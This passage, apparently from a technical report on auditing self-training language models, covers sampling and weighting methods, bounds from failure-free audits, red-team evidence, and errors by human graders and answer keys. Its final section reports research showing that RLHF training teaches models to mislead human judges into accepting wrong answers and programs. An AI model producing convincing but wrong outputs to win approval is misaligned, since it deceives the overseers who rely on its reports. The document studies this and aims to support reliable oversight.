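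In a paired audit, the auditors can use the test for damage to a single benchmark that Kübler and colleagues ran alongside their pooled test. For each group, with b losses and c gains, they calculate (b − c)/√(b + c), and they keep the largest value over all groups. They then repeatedly simulate every group's flips as fair coin tosses and count how often the largest simulated value is at least as high as the observed one. In Kübler and colleagues' simulations, this test had the most power when only one task had degraded, while the pooled test had the most when the damage was spread across tasks.

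The way inputs are grouped affects the result of the largest-drop test but not the pooled test, so the auditors have to name the strata before they see any labels. If they define a group around the worst cluster after looking through the errors, they have in effect tested every group they might have noticed, and a correction for 20 tests doesn't cover that. They can still use a suspicious cluster as a stratum in the next audit, with fresh inputs.

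### Weighting the oversampled inputs

Under the equal split, 77.5% of the labelled answers would be correct on average, although the model's accuracy is 91.5%. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by weighting each label by the inverse of its input's chance of selection. Easy inputs make up 90% of all inputs but only 50% of the labelled ones, so each of their labels counts 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times, while each hard input's label counts 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times.

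The same idea works when every input has its own chance of selection. If the auditors make M independent draws from a pool of N inputs, selecting input i with probability q_i each time, they estimate the error rate as

(1/M)·Σ e_i/(N·q_i),

where e_i is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The estimate is correct on average for any positive probabilities. It can still be useless in a single audit.

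Suppose auditors draw 100 labels from 10,000 inputs and give inputs on which the model is very confident only a fiftieth of the average chance of being drawn. To correct for this, each confident input they draw counts 50 times, so one confident mistake adds 50 percentage points to the estimated error rate. If the pool contains 500 such mistakes (5% of inputs), about 90% of audits will miss all of them and underestimate the error rate. Most of the rest will include one and give an estimate of at least 50%. The estimates are correct on average, but nobody runs enough audits for these errors to average out.

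Giving every input a minimum chance of selection limits how much any one label can count. If the auditors draw a quarter of the labels uniformly at random from the whole pool, every input has at least a quarter of the average chance of selection, so no label counts more than four times as much as it would in a uniform random sample.

### Active testing

Strata are a coarse guide to where errors are. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) selects individual inputs instead. A second model, called the surrogate, predicts how likely the audited model is to be wrong on each unlabelled input. The auditors sample an input in proportion to that prediction, label it, and can retrain the surrogate on the new label before the next draw. With a perfect surrogate, one weighted label would give the exact average loss, because dividing an input's loss by its chance of selection would give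 the same result for every input.

The method never draws the same input twice, so the weights need an adjustment. The m-th of M labels from a pool of N counts

v_m = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)]·[1/((N − m + 1)·q_m) − 1],

where q_m is the probability with which the auditors selected that input from those remaining. The weight is 1 if all remaining inputs had the same chance, and also if the auditors end up labelling the whole pool. Without weights, the model's loss came out clearly too high in one of the team's tests.

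On the image datasets Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling for the same precision. On CIFAR-100, which has more categories, it needed about half as many. The savings were similar when the team estimated accuracy instead of a graded loss. However, the surrogates in these tests were groups of neural networks trained on large labelled datasets, and people often use self-training because they don't have such datasets.

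In another test, with only 250 training images, Kossen and colleagues used the audited network's own uncertainty to choose which inputs to label. For one standard network this was worse than random sampling, presumably because the network was confident in many of its mistakes. Using a random forest, a much simpler kind of model, to guide the choice worked best in that case because its mistakes were different from the network's. The same problem could arise in self-training, where confidence can rise while accuracy falls. They also gave every input a minimum chance of selection to keep the weights bounded.

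Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, greatly reduced the computation the surrogate needs. Their surrogate was a language model with a few randomly chosen labelled examples in its prompt, and they never updated it. A 7-billion-parameter surrogate could guide the testing of a model ten times its size. On four text-classification tasks with up to 400 labels, the median squared estimation error was 32% lower than with random sampling, which is roughly equivalent to having 47% more random labels. They estimated a logarithmic loss, which becomes very large on confident mistakes, so the saving may differ for right-or-wrong labels.

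Active testing failed on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, when the 70-billion-parameter model served as both surrogate and target. The team found that 75% of the 45 sentences with the highest loss had the wrong label. After they removed high-loss sentences, the method worked again. As in the example above, the likely cause is that a surrogate that shares the model's confidence rarely selects a mislabelled sentence and gives it a large weight when it does. The method worked with the smaller surrogate on the same data.

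Auditors also need to know how far off their single estimate might be. Berrada and colleagues estimated this by resampling the weighted losses, and their nominal 95% intervals for the error contained the true value 88% of the time. They acknowledge that the calculation has no theoretical guarantee because the labels are not independent.

Later methods vary in how much they rely on the surrogate. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) uses it both to choose inputs and to predict the loss on the whole pool. This approach did much worse than weighting in most of Berrada and colleagues' tests with a low-compute surrogate. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) can work within strata that the auditors have already fixed. That seems safer for auditing a self-training loop, because a poor surrogate then can't leave a whole stratum with too few labels.

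### Searching for damage over time

Active testing looks for inputs that contribute most to an average. Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar (2025), in *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity*, introduced PASS, a method that looks for localized drift without strata defined in advance. At each step, PASS splits the labels between inputs close to earlier large errors and randomly chosen regions of the input space. The longer a region has gone without labels, the more likely it is to be chosen. An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart of the errors raises the alarm.

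The team simulated models that predict a number from two to eight input variables. They collected 20 labels per step and shifted the true values in 1% to 3% of the input space. All charts had an average run length of 200 steps. When half the labels were reserved for exploration, PASS had a detection delay on average 38.6% shorter than random sampling for a sudden shift in 1% of the space.

The delays were still long. With a fifth of the labels used for exploration and a shift three times the size of the random noise, PASS took 16 to 19 steps to detect the shift, or more than 300 labels. When the shift was only as large as the noise, detection took 105 to 120 steps, not much sooner than a false alarm would be expected. Most self-training loops would have ended by then. Using 80% of the labels for exploration was slower in nearly every setting, and Pyeon and colleagues recommend 20% to 50%.

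Applying this method to a language model would require a measure of how similar questions are, and the questions on which the model got worse would have to be close together under that measure. Pyeon and colleagues expect the method to extend to classification but tested it only on numerical predictions.

### Removing items that never flip

Only flips count in a paired comparison, so Kübler and colleagues looked for inputs whose results are unlikely to flip. They ran Llama-3.1 8B Instruct ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, with enough randomness to flip about 20% of the results in each run. The model was always right or always wrong on 5,604 questions, which they proposed dropping from future tests of compressed models.

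They then checked the idea on two compressed versions.

| Version | Flips, all questions | Flips left after removal | Flips among removed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 2,472 | 2,116 | 356 (14%) |
| 8-bit attention cache | 1,864 | 1,662 | 202 (11%) |

*From Kübler and colleagues; the last column is simple subtraction. They report 6,807 remaining questions, although 12,032 − 5,604 is 6,428.*

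The shorter test catches most of the flips with little more than half of the questions, which makes it useful for testing many compressed models. But the "stable" questions still flipped at a rate of 6% to 7% with 4-bit weights, so ten identical results do not show that a question won't flip, even without further training.

Self-training makes the assumption weaker. Suppose a round of training teaches the model a wrong rule that makes it fail 300 questions it had always answered correctly. Its accuracy on the full set falls by 2.5 points, but a test that leaves out those questions shows no change, however large the sample. The problem about the binary form of 199 in Xu and colleagues' experiment came close to this. At the original model's solve rate, there was about a one in eight chance that all ten attempts would succeed and the problem would be dropped from the list before training damaged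 it.

Auditors could sample the stable questions less often instead of dropping them. At the 4-bit flip rates, Neyman allocation would still take about a quarter of the inputs from the stable questions, and the audit would need only a little over 10% fewer inputs than a random sample. Most of the saving from removal therefore comes from assuming that nothing has happened to the removed questions. Where software can compare the answers, people judge only the disagreements, so removal saves few human labels. It does save computing time, which was Kübler and colleagues' aim.

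### Labels for training and a random share for measurement

A team that pays experts to label hard inputs will want to train on those labels too. Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, tested this kind of targeting in a self-training loop with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. After each round, they sought answers to the problems that the current version had failed. An untuned copy of the same model, limited to a fixed number of attempts, stood in for human labellers. After five rounds, accuracy on unseen school mathematics problems was 44.6%, compared with 42.0% when the labeller worked on randomly chosen problems. On programming tasks, random choice did slightly better, at 33.4% against 32.8%.

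Targeting does not always help training. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared four ways of selecting posts to train a hate-speech detector and found that none reliably beat random selection, whether humans or machines labeled the posts.

Such labels may be useful for training, but they can't measure the model's accuracy. Every problem in Amin and colleagues' targeted set is one that the model has just failed, so the set contains no information about how often it succeeds. Kossen and colleagues point out that methods for choosing training labels also tend to avoid inputs whose correct answers are inherently unpredictable, because the model can learn little from them. The model's errors on those inputs still count towards its accuracy. When the team chose test labels using a popular training criterion, their estimates were worse than when they used a simple measure of the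 model's uncertainty.

Every audit should therefore include some inputs drawn at random from everything the model handles. These inputs keep the weights bounded and show whether the surrogate or the chosen strata are missing errors. Only their labels can reveal failures that fall outside every known stratum.

Using labels on specific strata leaves fewer for the random sample. Suppose the auditors have 418 labels and use 300 of them on 20 strata, each with 2% of the inputs and an accuracy of 90%. If they draw the other 118 at random and weight everything correctly, the minimum detectable drop in overall accuracy is about eight points, compared with five if all 418 were drawn at random. But they have an 85% chance of noticing if accuracy in any one of the strata falls to 50%. If the loop's average accuracy falls by only a point or two over several rounds, a single audit would miss that decline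 with either allocation.

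## What an audit with no failures shows

An audit for rare, severe errors often finds none, even when the model makes them. In the earlier medical example, the new version gave dangerous answers to 6 of 1,000 questions and the old version to 2. At those rates, a random sample of 100 answers would contain no dangerous ones 55% of the time for the new version and 82% of the time for the old one. An audit with no failures is therefore weak evidence that the failure rate has not tripled, but it does put an upper limit on that rate.

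### The exact bound and the rule of three

If a model fails on a share p of inputs, a random output is free of failure with probability 1 − p. The probability that n independent outputs are all free of failure is

(1 − p)^n.

With 100 outputs, a model that fails 1% of the time gets a clean audit 37% of the time, and a model that fails 0.1% of the time gets one 90% of the time. To find the upper limit, auditors look for the failure rate at which a clean audit would happen only 5% of the time:

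(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 100 outputs, this 95% upper bound is 2.95%. It is the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit for a count of zero. Because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, the bound for n outputs is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. Kaur traces it to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026).

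| Clean outputs | 95% upper bound | Chance of a clean audit at a 1% failure rate | Chance at a 0.1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 37% | 90% |
| 313 | 0.95% | 4.3% | 73% |
| 418 | 0.71% | 1.5% | 66% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | below 0.01% | 37% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | practically 0 | 5% |

*Calculated from the formulas above. An audit of 418 outputs is the size needed for the standard case.*

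Changing the confidence level changes only the 0.05. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying policies trained by reinforcement learning, uses 90% confidence and needs about 45 episodes without a failure to bound the failure rate at 5%. At 95% confidence it would need 59.

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A model that never fails and one that fails once in 10,000 outputs will both pass a 100-output audit almost every time. A single failure in 100 outputs raises the bound to 4.7%.

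### False certification in public safety tests

Kaur applied the same formula to eight public test suites for language models. Kaur uses "false certification" to mean that a model with a given failure rate shows no failures on a test. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the probability of this is 73.1% for StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, and 59.4% for AdvBench, which has 520. It is still 12.2% for the largest suite, which has 2,100. Reducing the probability below 5% takes 2,995 prompts, and below 1% takes 4,603. At a failure rate of 1%, however, 299 prompts are enough to get below 5%, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many.

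Kaur concludes that current suites are large enough for common harms and far too small for rare ones. Kaur compares only the suites' sizes, although one of them, XSTest, measures how often models refuse harmless requests, and another is a multiple-choice test.

We can't tell from the 73.1% alone what share of models with a clean result fail 0.1% of the time, because that share also depends on how common models with that failure rate are.

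Showing that a failure rate is below a given limit takes far fewer prompts than detecting a change in it. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 3,680 prompts per model. Auditors could therefore rule out a 1% failure rate with 299 failure-free outputs and still have little idea whether the last round of training had doubled or halved the rate.

A clean result can still be strong evidence when failures would be common. With 520 prompts, it is about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%. Exactly one failure would also be more likely at the lower rate, by a factor of about 7, because a model that fails 1% of the time would average about five. But a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely at a rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%.

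### What auditors must assume about a clean audit

Auditors who find no failures in 100 outputs can conclude that users will see failures at most 3% of the time only if they assume that the inputs represent real use, the outputs are independent, the graders recognise every failure, and the audited model is the one in use. An audit can find no failures even when one of these assumptions is false.

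Suppose the auditors take 100 questions from an English textbook, but a tenth of the patients write in Spanish and the model answers half of their questions dangerously. The failure rate is at least 5%, and no number of textbook questions would reveal it. Small differences in wording can also change how often a model fails. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had another language model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording.

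Kaur compared the prompts in two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries to measure how far the benchmarks are from ordinary use. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. They may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur could not check this because no large public collection of attacks exists.

Outputs are not independent when they share a source. If the auditors collect ten answers to each of ten questions, and the model always fails or always succeeds on a given question, the effective sample size drops from 100 to ten and the upper bound rises from 3% to 26%. If the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.1, dividing the 100 outputs by the design effect gives a bound of about 5.5%. Kaur warns that this shortcut is approximate and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each question has its own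 failure rate. That model gives a bound of about 4.2%.

Published results do not always specify what the auditors counted. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card omits how many were harmful. The published count limits the share of prompts that can cause a failure, but it does not give the share of responses that are failures, which is what users experience.

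Graders can also overlook a failure, such as a wrong dose that looks plausible. If they recognise only half of the failures, the bound doubles to about 6%.

Finally, a model may behave differently in use than in the audit, even if its weights are the same. Angell and colleagues first gave five models the 313 StrongREJECT requests and took one answer to each, always choosing the most probable next token. Olmo-3-7B gave a harmful answer to one request (0.3%). When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, Olmo-3-7B gave at least one harmful answer to 17.9% of the requests. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 1.6% to 74%. A request counts toward these larger figures if even one of its 10,000 answers is harmful, so they are not failure rates. But they show that one harmless answer is weak evidence of how a model will respond when many people ask the same question.

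### Ten clean audits of ten versions

A self-training loop changes the model's weights each round. Suppose auditors check 100 fresh outputs after each of ten rounds and find no failures. The formula gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate for all 1,000 outputs combined. But the current model produced only 100 of them, so the upper bound on its own failure rate is still 3%.

If the first nine versions never fail and the tenth fails 1% of the time, all ten audits will be clean 37% of the time, but a 95% bound should be wrong at most 5% of the time. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) states that the exact interval requires independent trials with the same failure probability, a condition that pooling breaks.

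The pooled audits, with no failures in 1,000 outputs, limit the average failure rate of the ten versions to 0.3%. This bound holds even if the versions have different failure rates, because for any given average, 1,000 clean outputs are most likely when all the rates are equal. But the average would also be 0.3% if nine versions never failed and the current one failed 3% of the time, so the earlier audits add nothing to what the last 100 outputs showed about the current model.

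Pooling would work if the auditors knew that the failure rate had never risen. Every earlier version would then fail at least as often as the current one, so a clean audit of any of them would also be evidence that the current model rarely fails. But the auditors can't assume this, because the audits are meant to detect a rise in the failure rate.

The old inputs can still help if the auditors run the current model on them. Where software can match the new answers to the old ones, people need to judge only those that have changed. If a tenth of the 900 earlier answers are different, 90 extra judgements bring the total to 1,000 results for the current model, which puts an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate if none of them is a failure. The earlier precautions for reused inputs still apply, and the saving mostly disappears for free-form answers.

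### What prior knowledge adds

A Bayesian analysis can give a smaller upper bound from the same 100 outputs by including what the auditors already know. If they start by treating every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the upper bound is 2.92%, almost the same as before. To lower it substantially, they need a prior that gives more weight to low failure rates.

Suppose the auditors want to claim, with 95% probability, that the failure rate is below 0.1%. The simplest family of priors represents earlier knowledge as a number of clean outputs already seen, and this claim would require a prior equivalent to about 2,900 of them. That prior alone gives a 94.5% probability that the rate is below 0.1%. The audit raises the probability to 95%, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior.

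Records of similar training runs could justify such confidence, but a new kind of loop has no such records. Even with good records, a clean audit may add little. Suppose one round in ten raises the rate of dangerous answers from 0.01% to 1%. A clean audit of 100 outputs lowers the probability that the latest round did so from 10% to 3.9%. If a bad round raises the rate only to 0.1%, the same audit lowers the probability only to 9.2%.

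Kaur uses prior odds to decide how much evidence to demand. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the model is equally likely to be either beforehand, an audit with no failures must raise the odds that it is safe by a factor of 100. That takes 9,204 prompts if an unsafe model fails on 0.1% of them and a safe one fails half as often. If reliable prior knowledge makes the model nine times as likely to be safe as unsafe, about 4,800 prompts are enough, which is still far more than most human audits use.

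### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Several research teams have tried to estimate how often rare failures occur without waiting for one to appear in a random sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from queries that come close to causing a failure. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a random answer to it shows the failure. A query whose answer in a test doesn't show the failure may still have an elicitation probability of 1%.

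The team converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score rises. The team fits a line to the ten highest-scoring test queries and extends it to predict the worst query's score in a much larger set.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability of eliciting a harmful answer with any single query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. In most of these experiments, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful text from the model's token probabilities, which required no human labels.

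A human audit that finds no failures with one answer per query provides nothing to extrapolate from, because every observed elicitation probability is zero. Sampling 100 answers to each of 100 queries would take 10,000 human judgements, so in practice the method needs software that recognises the failure. It also assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when they don't. In a self-training loop, each version of the model would need its own forecast.

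Angell and colleagues make the failure more common instead. They alter the model's internal activations to produce an unsafe version, sample answers from it, and correct for the change with the kind of weighting described in the previous section. If x_1, …, x_k are the sampled answers, the estimated failure probability for one query is

(1/k)·Σ h(x_i)·p(x_i)/q(x_i),

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, p is the answer's probability under the original model and q its probability under the unsafe version. An answer that the unsafe version writes 1,000 times as often counts for a thousandth. With 500 samples per query, the team could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000, and the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling.

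The calculation requires access to the model's weights, and the team needs examples of the failure to know how to alter the model. They used another model as the judge. If the original model has a different kind of failure that the unsafe version almost never produces, most estimates will miss it. The method is therefore better suited to tracking a known danger from round to round than to finding a new one.

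In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare events in stages. At each stage, they keep the prompts with the most extreme outputs and generate variations of them for the next. Multiplying the shares kept gives the event's probability. If each stage keeps a tenth, four stages reach an event with a probability of one in 10,000. They used this method to study excessively long and repetitive answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. Length and repetition come in degrees, so each stage can move closer to the target, but a fatal dosage error may have no mild form to guide the search. The prompts also come from a mathematical construction, and Eshra and colleagues warn that their probabilities do not estimate how often failures occur in real use.

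*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) describes a certification scheme that estimates the probability of a failure even if none occurred in testing. A regulator first sets an acceptable failure probability and a range of inputs. The test then makes random small changes to an input, records the highest confidence the model gives to any wrong answer each time, and fits a normal curve to these values, transforming them first if necessary. The tail of the curve gives the probability of a failure. This estimate depends on the shape of the distribution, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that the values are not normal in every domain. A self-trained model can also become very confident in a few particular wrong answers, which a curve fitted to its ordinary behaviour might not predict.

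Nazeri and colleagues avoid such assumptions, but their method adds only a lower bound on the probability of harm. Their program searches the possible answers to a single prompt, starting with those most likely to be harmful, and adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. The true probability of harm must be at least this sum. In one experiment, ordinary sampling produced no harmful answers and gave an interval from 0% to 26%, and the program raised the lower limit to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. This proves that the model can produce harmful answers, but the method cannot show that a model is safe, because the harmful answers it has not found could have any total probability up to the upper limit from sampling.

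### Proving part of the system safe

Some engineering standards are too strict to verify by sampling alone. Levy and Perl cite an aviation requirement that critical functions such as flight control fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, calculate that bounding the failure probability at 10⁻⁹ per run would take about three billion runs without a failure.

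For ordinary software, proving that some inputs can't cause a failure reduces the number of test runs needed. In one example, a safety monitor always gives the correct result for inputs below 50, which make up 99.43% of its use. Only the other 0.57% need testing. Sixteen runs without a failure on those inputs are enough to show that the overall failure rate is below 0.1%, compared with 2,995 on random inputs.

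The proof relies on the program's explicit branches, which a language model does not have. The proof could still cover ordinary software around the model, such as a filter that blocks any dose above a fixed limit. Sampling only a group that auditors think is risky does not give the same guarantee.

### Searching for one failure

Red teams try to make a model fail, while a random audit estimates how often it fails in use. If a red team finds three dangerous answers in 5,000 attempts, the model can give dangerous answers, but 3 in 5,000 is not its failure rate in use. The team chose its prompts to cause failures, and ordinary users may ask such questions far more or less often. Engineers can repair a fault after seeing one example, but they need inputs drawn from real use to decide whether it is rare enough to tolerate.

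A search that finds no faults can be stronger evidence of safety than a clean random sample if the search would probably have found a fault that existed. Kaur gives an invented example of a red-team campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. The campaign is then nine times as likely to fail if the model is safe. About 4,400 random prompts without a failure would be equally strong evidence for a failure rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1%. But if the campaign also succeeds against 90% of safe models, a failed campaign isn't evidence either way.

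This calculation counts each independent campaign as one trial, however many prompts it includes. An expert who tries 100 prompts and adapts each one to the last answer has run one trial.

To measure a campaign's success rate, the team needs a model known to have the fault. The team could make one by training a copy of its model to give wrong dosages, then check how often red-teamers who don't know about the change discover it. They may find a planted fault more easily than one the loop produces, in which case an unsuccessful search of the real model would be weaker evidence that the fault is absent than the measured success rate suggests.

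## Errors made by human labellers

Labellers sometimes reject a model's correct answer or accept a wrong one. Most of the sample sizes given so far don't account for these errors, so they are too small when answers are hard to grade.

A grader's sensitivity (Se) is the probability of marking a correct answer as correct, and specificity (Sp) is the probability of marking a wrong answer as wrong. If the model's accuracy is p, the graders mark as correct a share

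a = Se·p + (1 − Sp)·(1 − p) = (Se + Sp − 1)·p + (1 − Sp).

The last term doesn't depend on the model, so it cancels when auditors subtract one round's score from another's:

observed drop = true drop × (Se + Sp − 1).

If labellers have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a true fall from 80% to 75% appears in the labels as a fall from 74% to 70%. The audit then has to detect a drop of four points instead of five, in scores that vary more, so the earlier formula gives about 767 labels instead of 418.

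| Sensitivity | Specificity | Scores before → after | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 80.0% → 75.0% | 418 |
| 95% | 95% | 77.0% → 72.5% | 564 |
| 90% | 90% | 74.0% → 70.0% | 767 |
| 80% | 80% | 68.0% → 65.0% | 1,518 |
| 99% | 70% | 85.2% → 81.8% | 695 |
| 70% | 99% | 56.2% → 52.8% | 1,285 |

*Standard case, with a baseline known exactly as these graders would score it.*

In the last two rows, labelling errors shrink the measured drop by the same factor, but detecting it takes only about half as many labels with lenient graders as with strict ones. Leniency pushes the scores towards 100%, where they vary less. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 100%, the graders do no better than guessing, and no sample is large enough to detect the drop.

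The baseline has to come from equally accurate graders. If the auditors compare these graders' scores with an 80% baseline from error-free labels, the original 418-label audit falsely shows a drop about 90% of the time when the model hasn't changed.

### Correcting the score

Epidemiologists use the Rogan-Gladen correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It solves the formula above for p:

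p̂ = (a + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

A graded score of 70% becomes (0.70 − 0.10)/0.80 = 75%. This removes the bias, but dividing by 0.80 enlarges the sampling error. With 418 labels and a graded score of 74%, the standard error rises from 2.1 to 2.7 points, compared with 2.0 for error-free labels. The correction doesn't make a drop easier to detect, because it enlarges the drop and its standard error by the same factor.

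Auditors also have to estimate sensitivity and specificity, usually by giving graders answers whose correctness is already established. If m₁ of these are correct and m₀ are wrong, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

[a(1 − a)/n + p²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − p)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

With 100 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, the standard error in the example rises to 4.1 points. Using 160 correct answers and 40 wrong ones lowers it to 3.8, because most of the model's answers are correct and an error in the estimated sensitivity affects every correct answer.

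The correction is most useful for reporting accuracy or the size of a drop. Auditors who only want to test whether accuracy fell between two rounds can compare the uncorrected scores, as long as the graders were equally accurate in both rounds.

### Errors that change between rounds

Random grading errors make a drop in accuracy harder to detect, but a constant bias does little harm to a comparison between two versions of a model. Suppose graders accept every correct answer and a tenth of the wrong ones. If true accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, they will score the two versions at 82% and 77.5%. Both scores are too high, but the measured drop is 4.5 points, close to the true drop of 5.

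A bias that changes is much more dangerous than a constant one. If the model's accuracy stays at 80% but the graders' sensitivity falls from 90% to 85%, the score drops from 74% to 70%, as it would if accuracy had really fallen five points. An audit with 767 labels then gives a false alarm 80% of the time, and a larger sample makes a false alarm more likely.

A change in the graders can also hide a real drop. If the model's accuracy falls to 75% while the graders' specificity falls from 90% to 74%, the measured score stays at 74%.

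Grader drift is a change over time in how people apply the same standard. Graders may tire, become stricter with experience, or leave and be replaced. Clear written instructions help. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, human evaluations of generated text rarely produce replicable results because of insufficient documentation.

### False flips in paired audits

Grading errors do more damage when people separately judge two answers to the same input. If both answers are correct and graders accept 90% of correct answers (90% sensitivity), they will accept one and reject the other 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. Such false flips are equally common when both answers are wrong and graders reject 90% of wrong answers (90% specificity).

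With a true flip rate of 10%, false flips appear on 0.9 × 18% = 16.2% of inputs. The graders recognise most of the true flips, reverse a few and miss the rest, so true flips add another 8.2% of inputs. The observed flip rate is therefore 24.4%, and about two-thirds of the observed flips are false. False flips occur equally often in both directions, so they add noise but don't create a drop.

| What people judge | Inputs | Judgements |
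|---|---|---|
| Both answers, without errors | 247 | 494 |
| Both answers | 943 | 1,886 |
| Both answers, only where they differ | 317 | 63 |
| The correct answer, only where the models differ | 387 | 39 |

*Standard case with a true flip rate of 10%. Except in the first row, graders are right 90% of the time. The last two rows assume that every difference is a true flip, as on yes-or-no questions.*

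Comparing the answers with software first is even more useful when graders make mistakes, because it also prevents false flips on identical answers. Almost every pair of free-form answers differs, so auditors have to allow for the second row when grading them.

### Errors in published answer keys

Benchmarks contain wrong labels even after their makers have checked them. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five crowdworkers reviewed each flagged example that was checked. On average, they confirmed 51% of the flags. The estimated error rates ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10.1% for sketches, with an average of 3.3%. This average is a lower bound because nobody checked the unflagged examples.

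Language-model benchmarks have similar problems. *Jais 3* (2026) cites an estimate by Gema and colleagues that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors. If such errors only cause correct answers to be marked wrong, and do so at random, the standard audit needs about 550 labels instead of 418.

Answer keys contain more errors when the questions are harder. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physics faculty and graduate researchers review six benchmarks, matching each problem to someone in its subfield. Of 308 apparent model errors, the reviewers attributed 194 to faulty questions or reference answers, 95 to the grading and 19 to the model. Most of the grading errors came from software that failed to recognise equivalent formulas, such as P/(3√6) and √6·P/18.

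Those totals overstate how common faults are, because on four of the benchmarks the team reviewed only questions that one model had failed on every attempt. But on CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, they reviewed all 50 questions, repaired 29 and discarded one. The score of GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. If the faults reduced its score by the same proportion at any level of accuracy, a five-point drop on the corrected test would have been a 3.5-point drop on the original.

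Clinical labels can be just as bad. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), an automated audit flagged 279 of 1,047 labels (26.6%) as likely errors. Physicians reviewed seven of the flagged labels and agreed with the audit on all seven. By the bound for a clean audit, they might still reject up to 35% of the flags if they reviewed them all.

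Checking only the questions a model fails finds label errors efficiently but misses errors in the rest. *Jais 3* acknowledges that such an audit can't detect faults in questions that every selected model answers "correctly". *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) corrected questions that one system had answered confidently but was marked wrong on, so the error rate of the whole benchmark remains unknown. Checking a random sample of the other labels fills this gap. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that 81% of the items its method flagged were mislabelled or subjective, as were 3% of the unflagged ones.

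Errors in an answer key often leave the ranking of models unchanged. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, used a language model to check answer keys, and clinicians have not yet reviewed the questions it flagged. Removing 125 flagged questions raised the accuracy of all twelve models by two to three points but barely changed their order. Northcutt and colleagues also found that correcting the labels on two image benchmarks did not change the rankings.

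However, Northcutt and colleagues also found that larger models reproduced systematic label errors more often than smaller ones, and so got credit for wrong answers. In the study based on item response theory, one reward model (a model that scores answers for training) agreed with 78% of the detected wrong labels, compared with 38% for its peers, possibly because it had seen the benchmark. In a self-training loop, a model that learns the mistakes in the answer key would score higher on those questions while becoming less accurate.

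### Answers that become more convincing

Training can also change how easily people recognise a model's mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a reward model imitating them, rate highly. The tasks were answering two-choice questions about long passages, with an argument for each answer, and writing programs.

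The team recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students. They had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and earned more for correct verdicts. They judged outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing whether the model produced them before or after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
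| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

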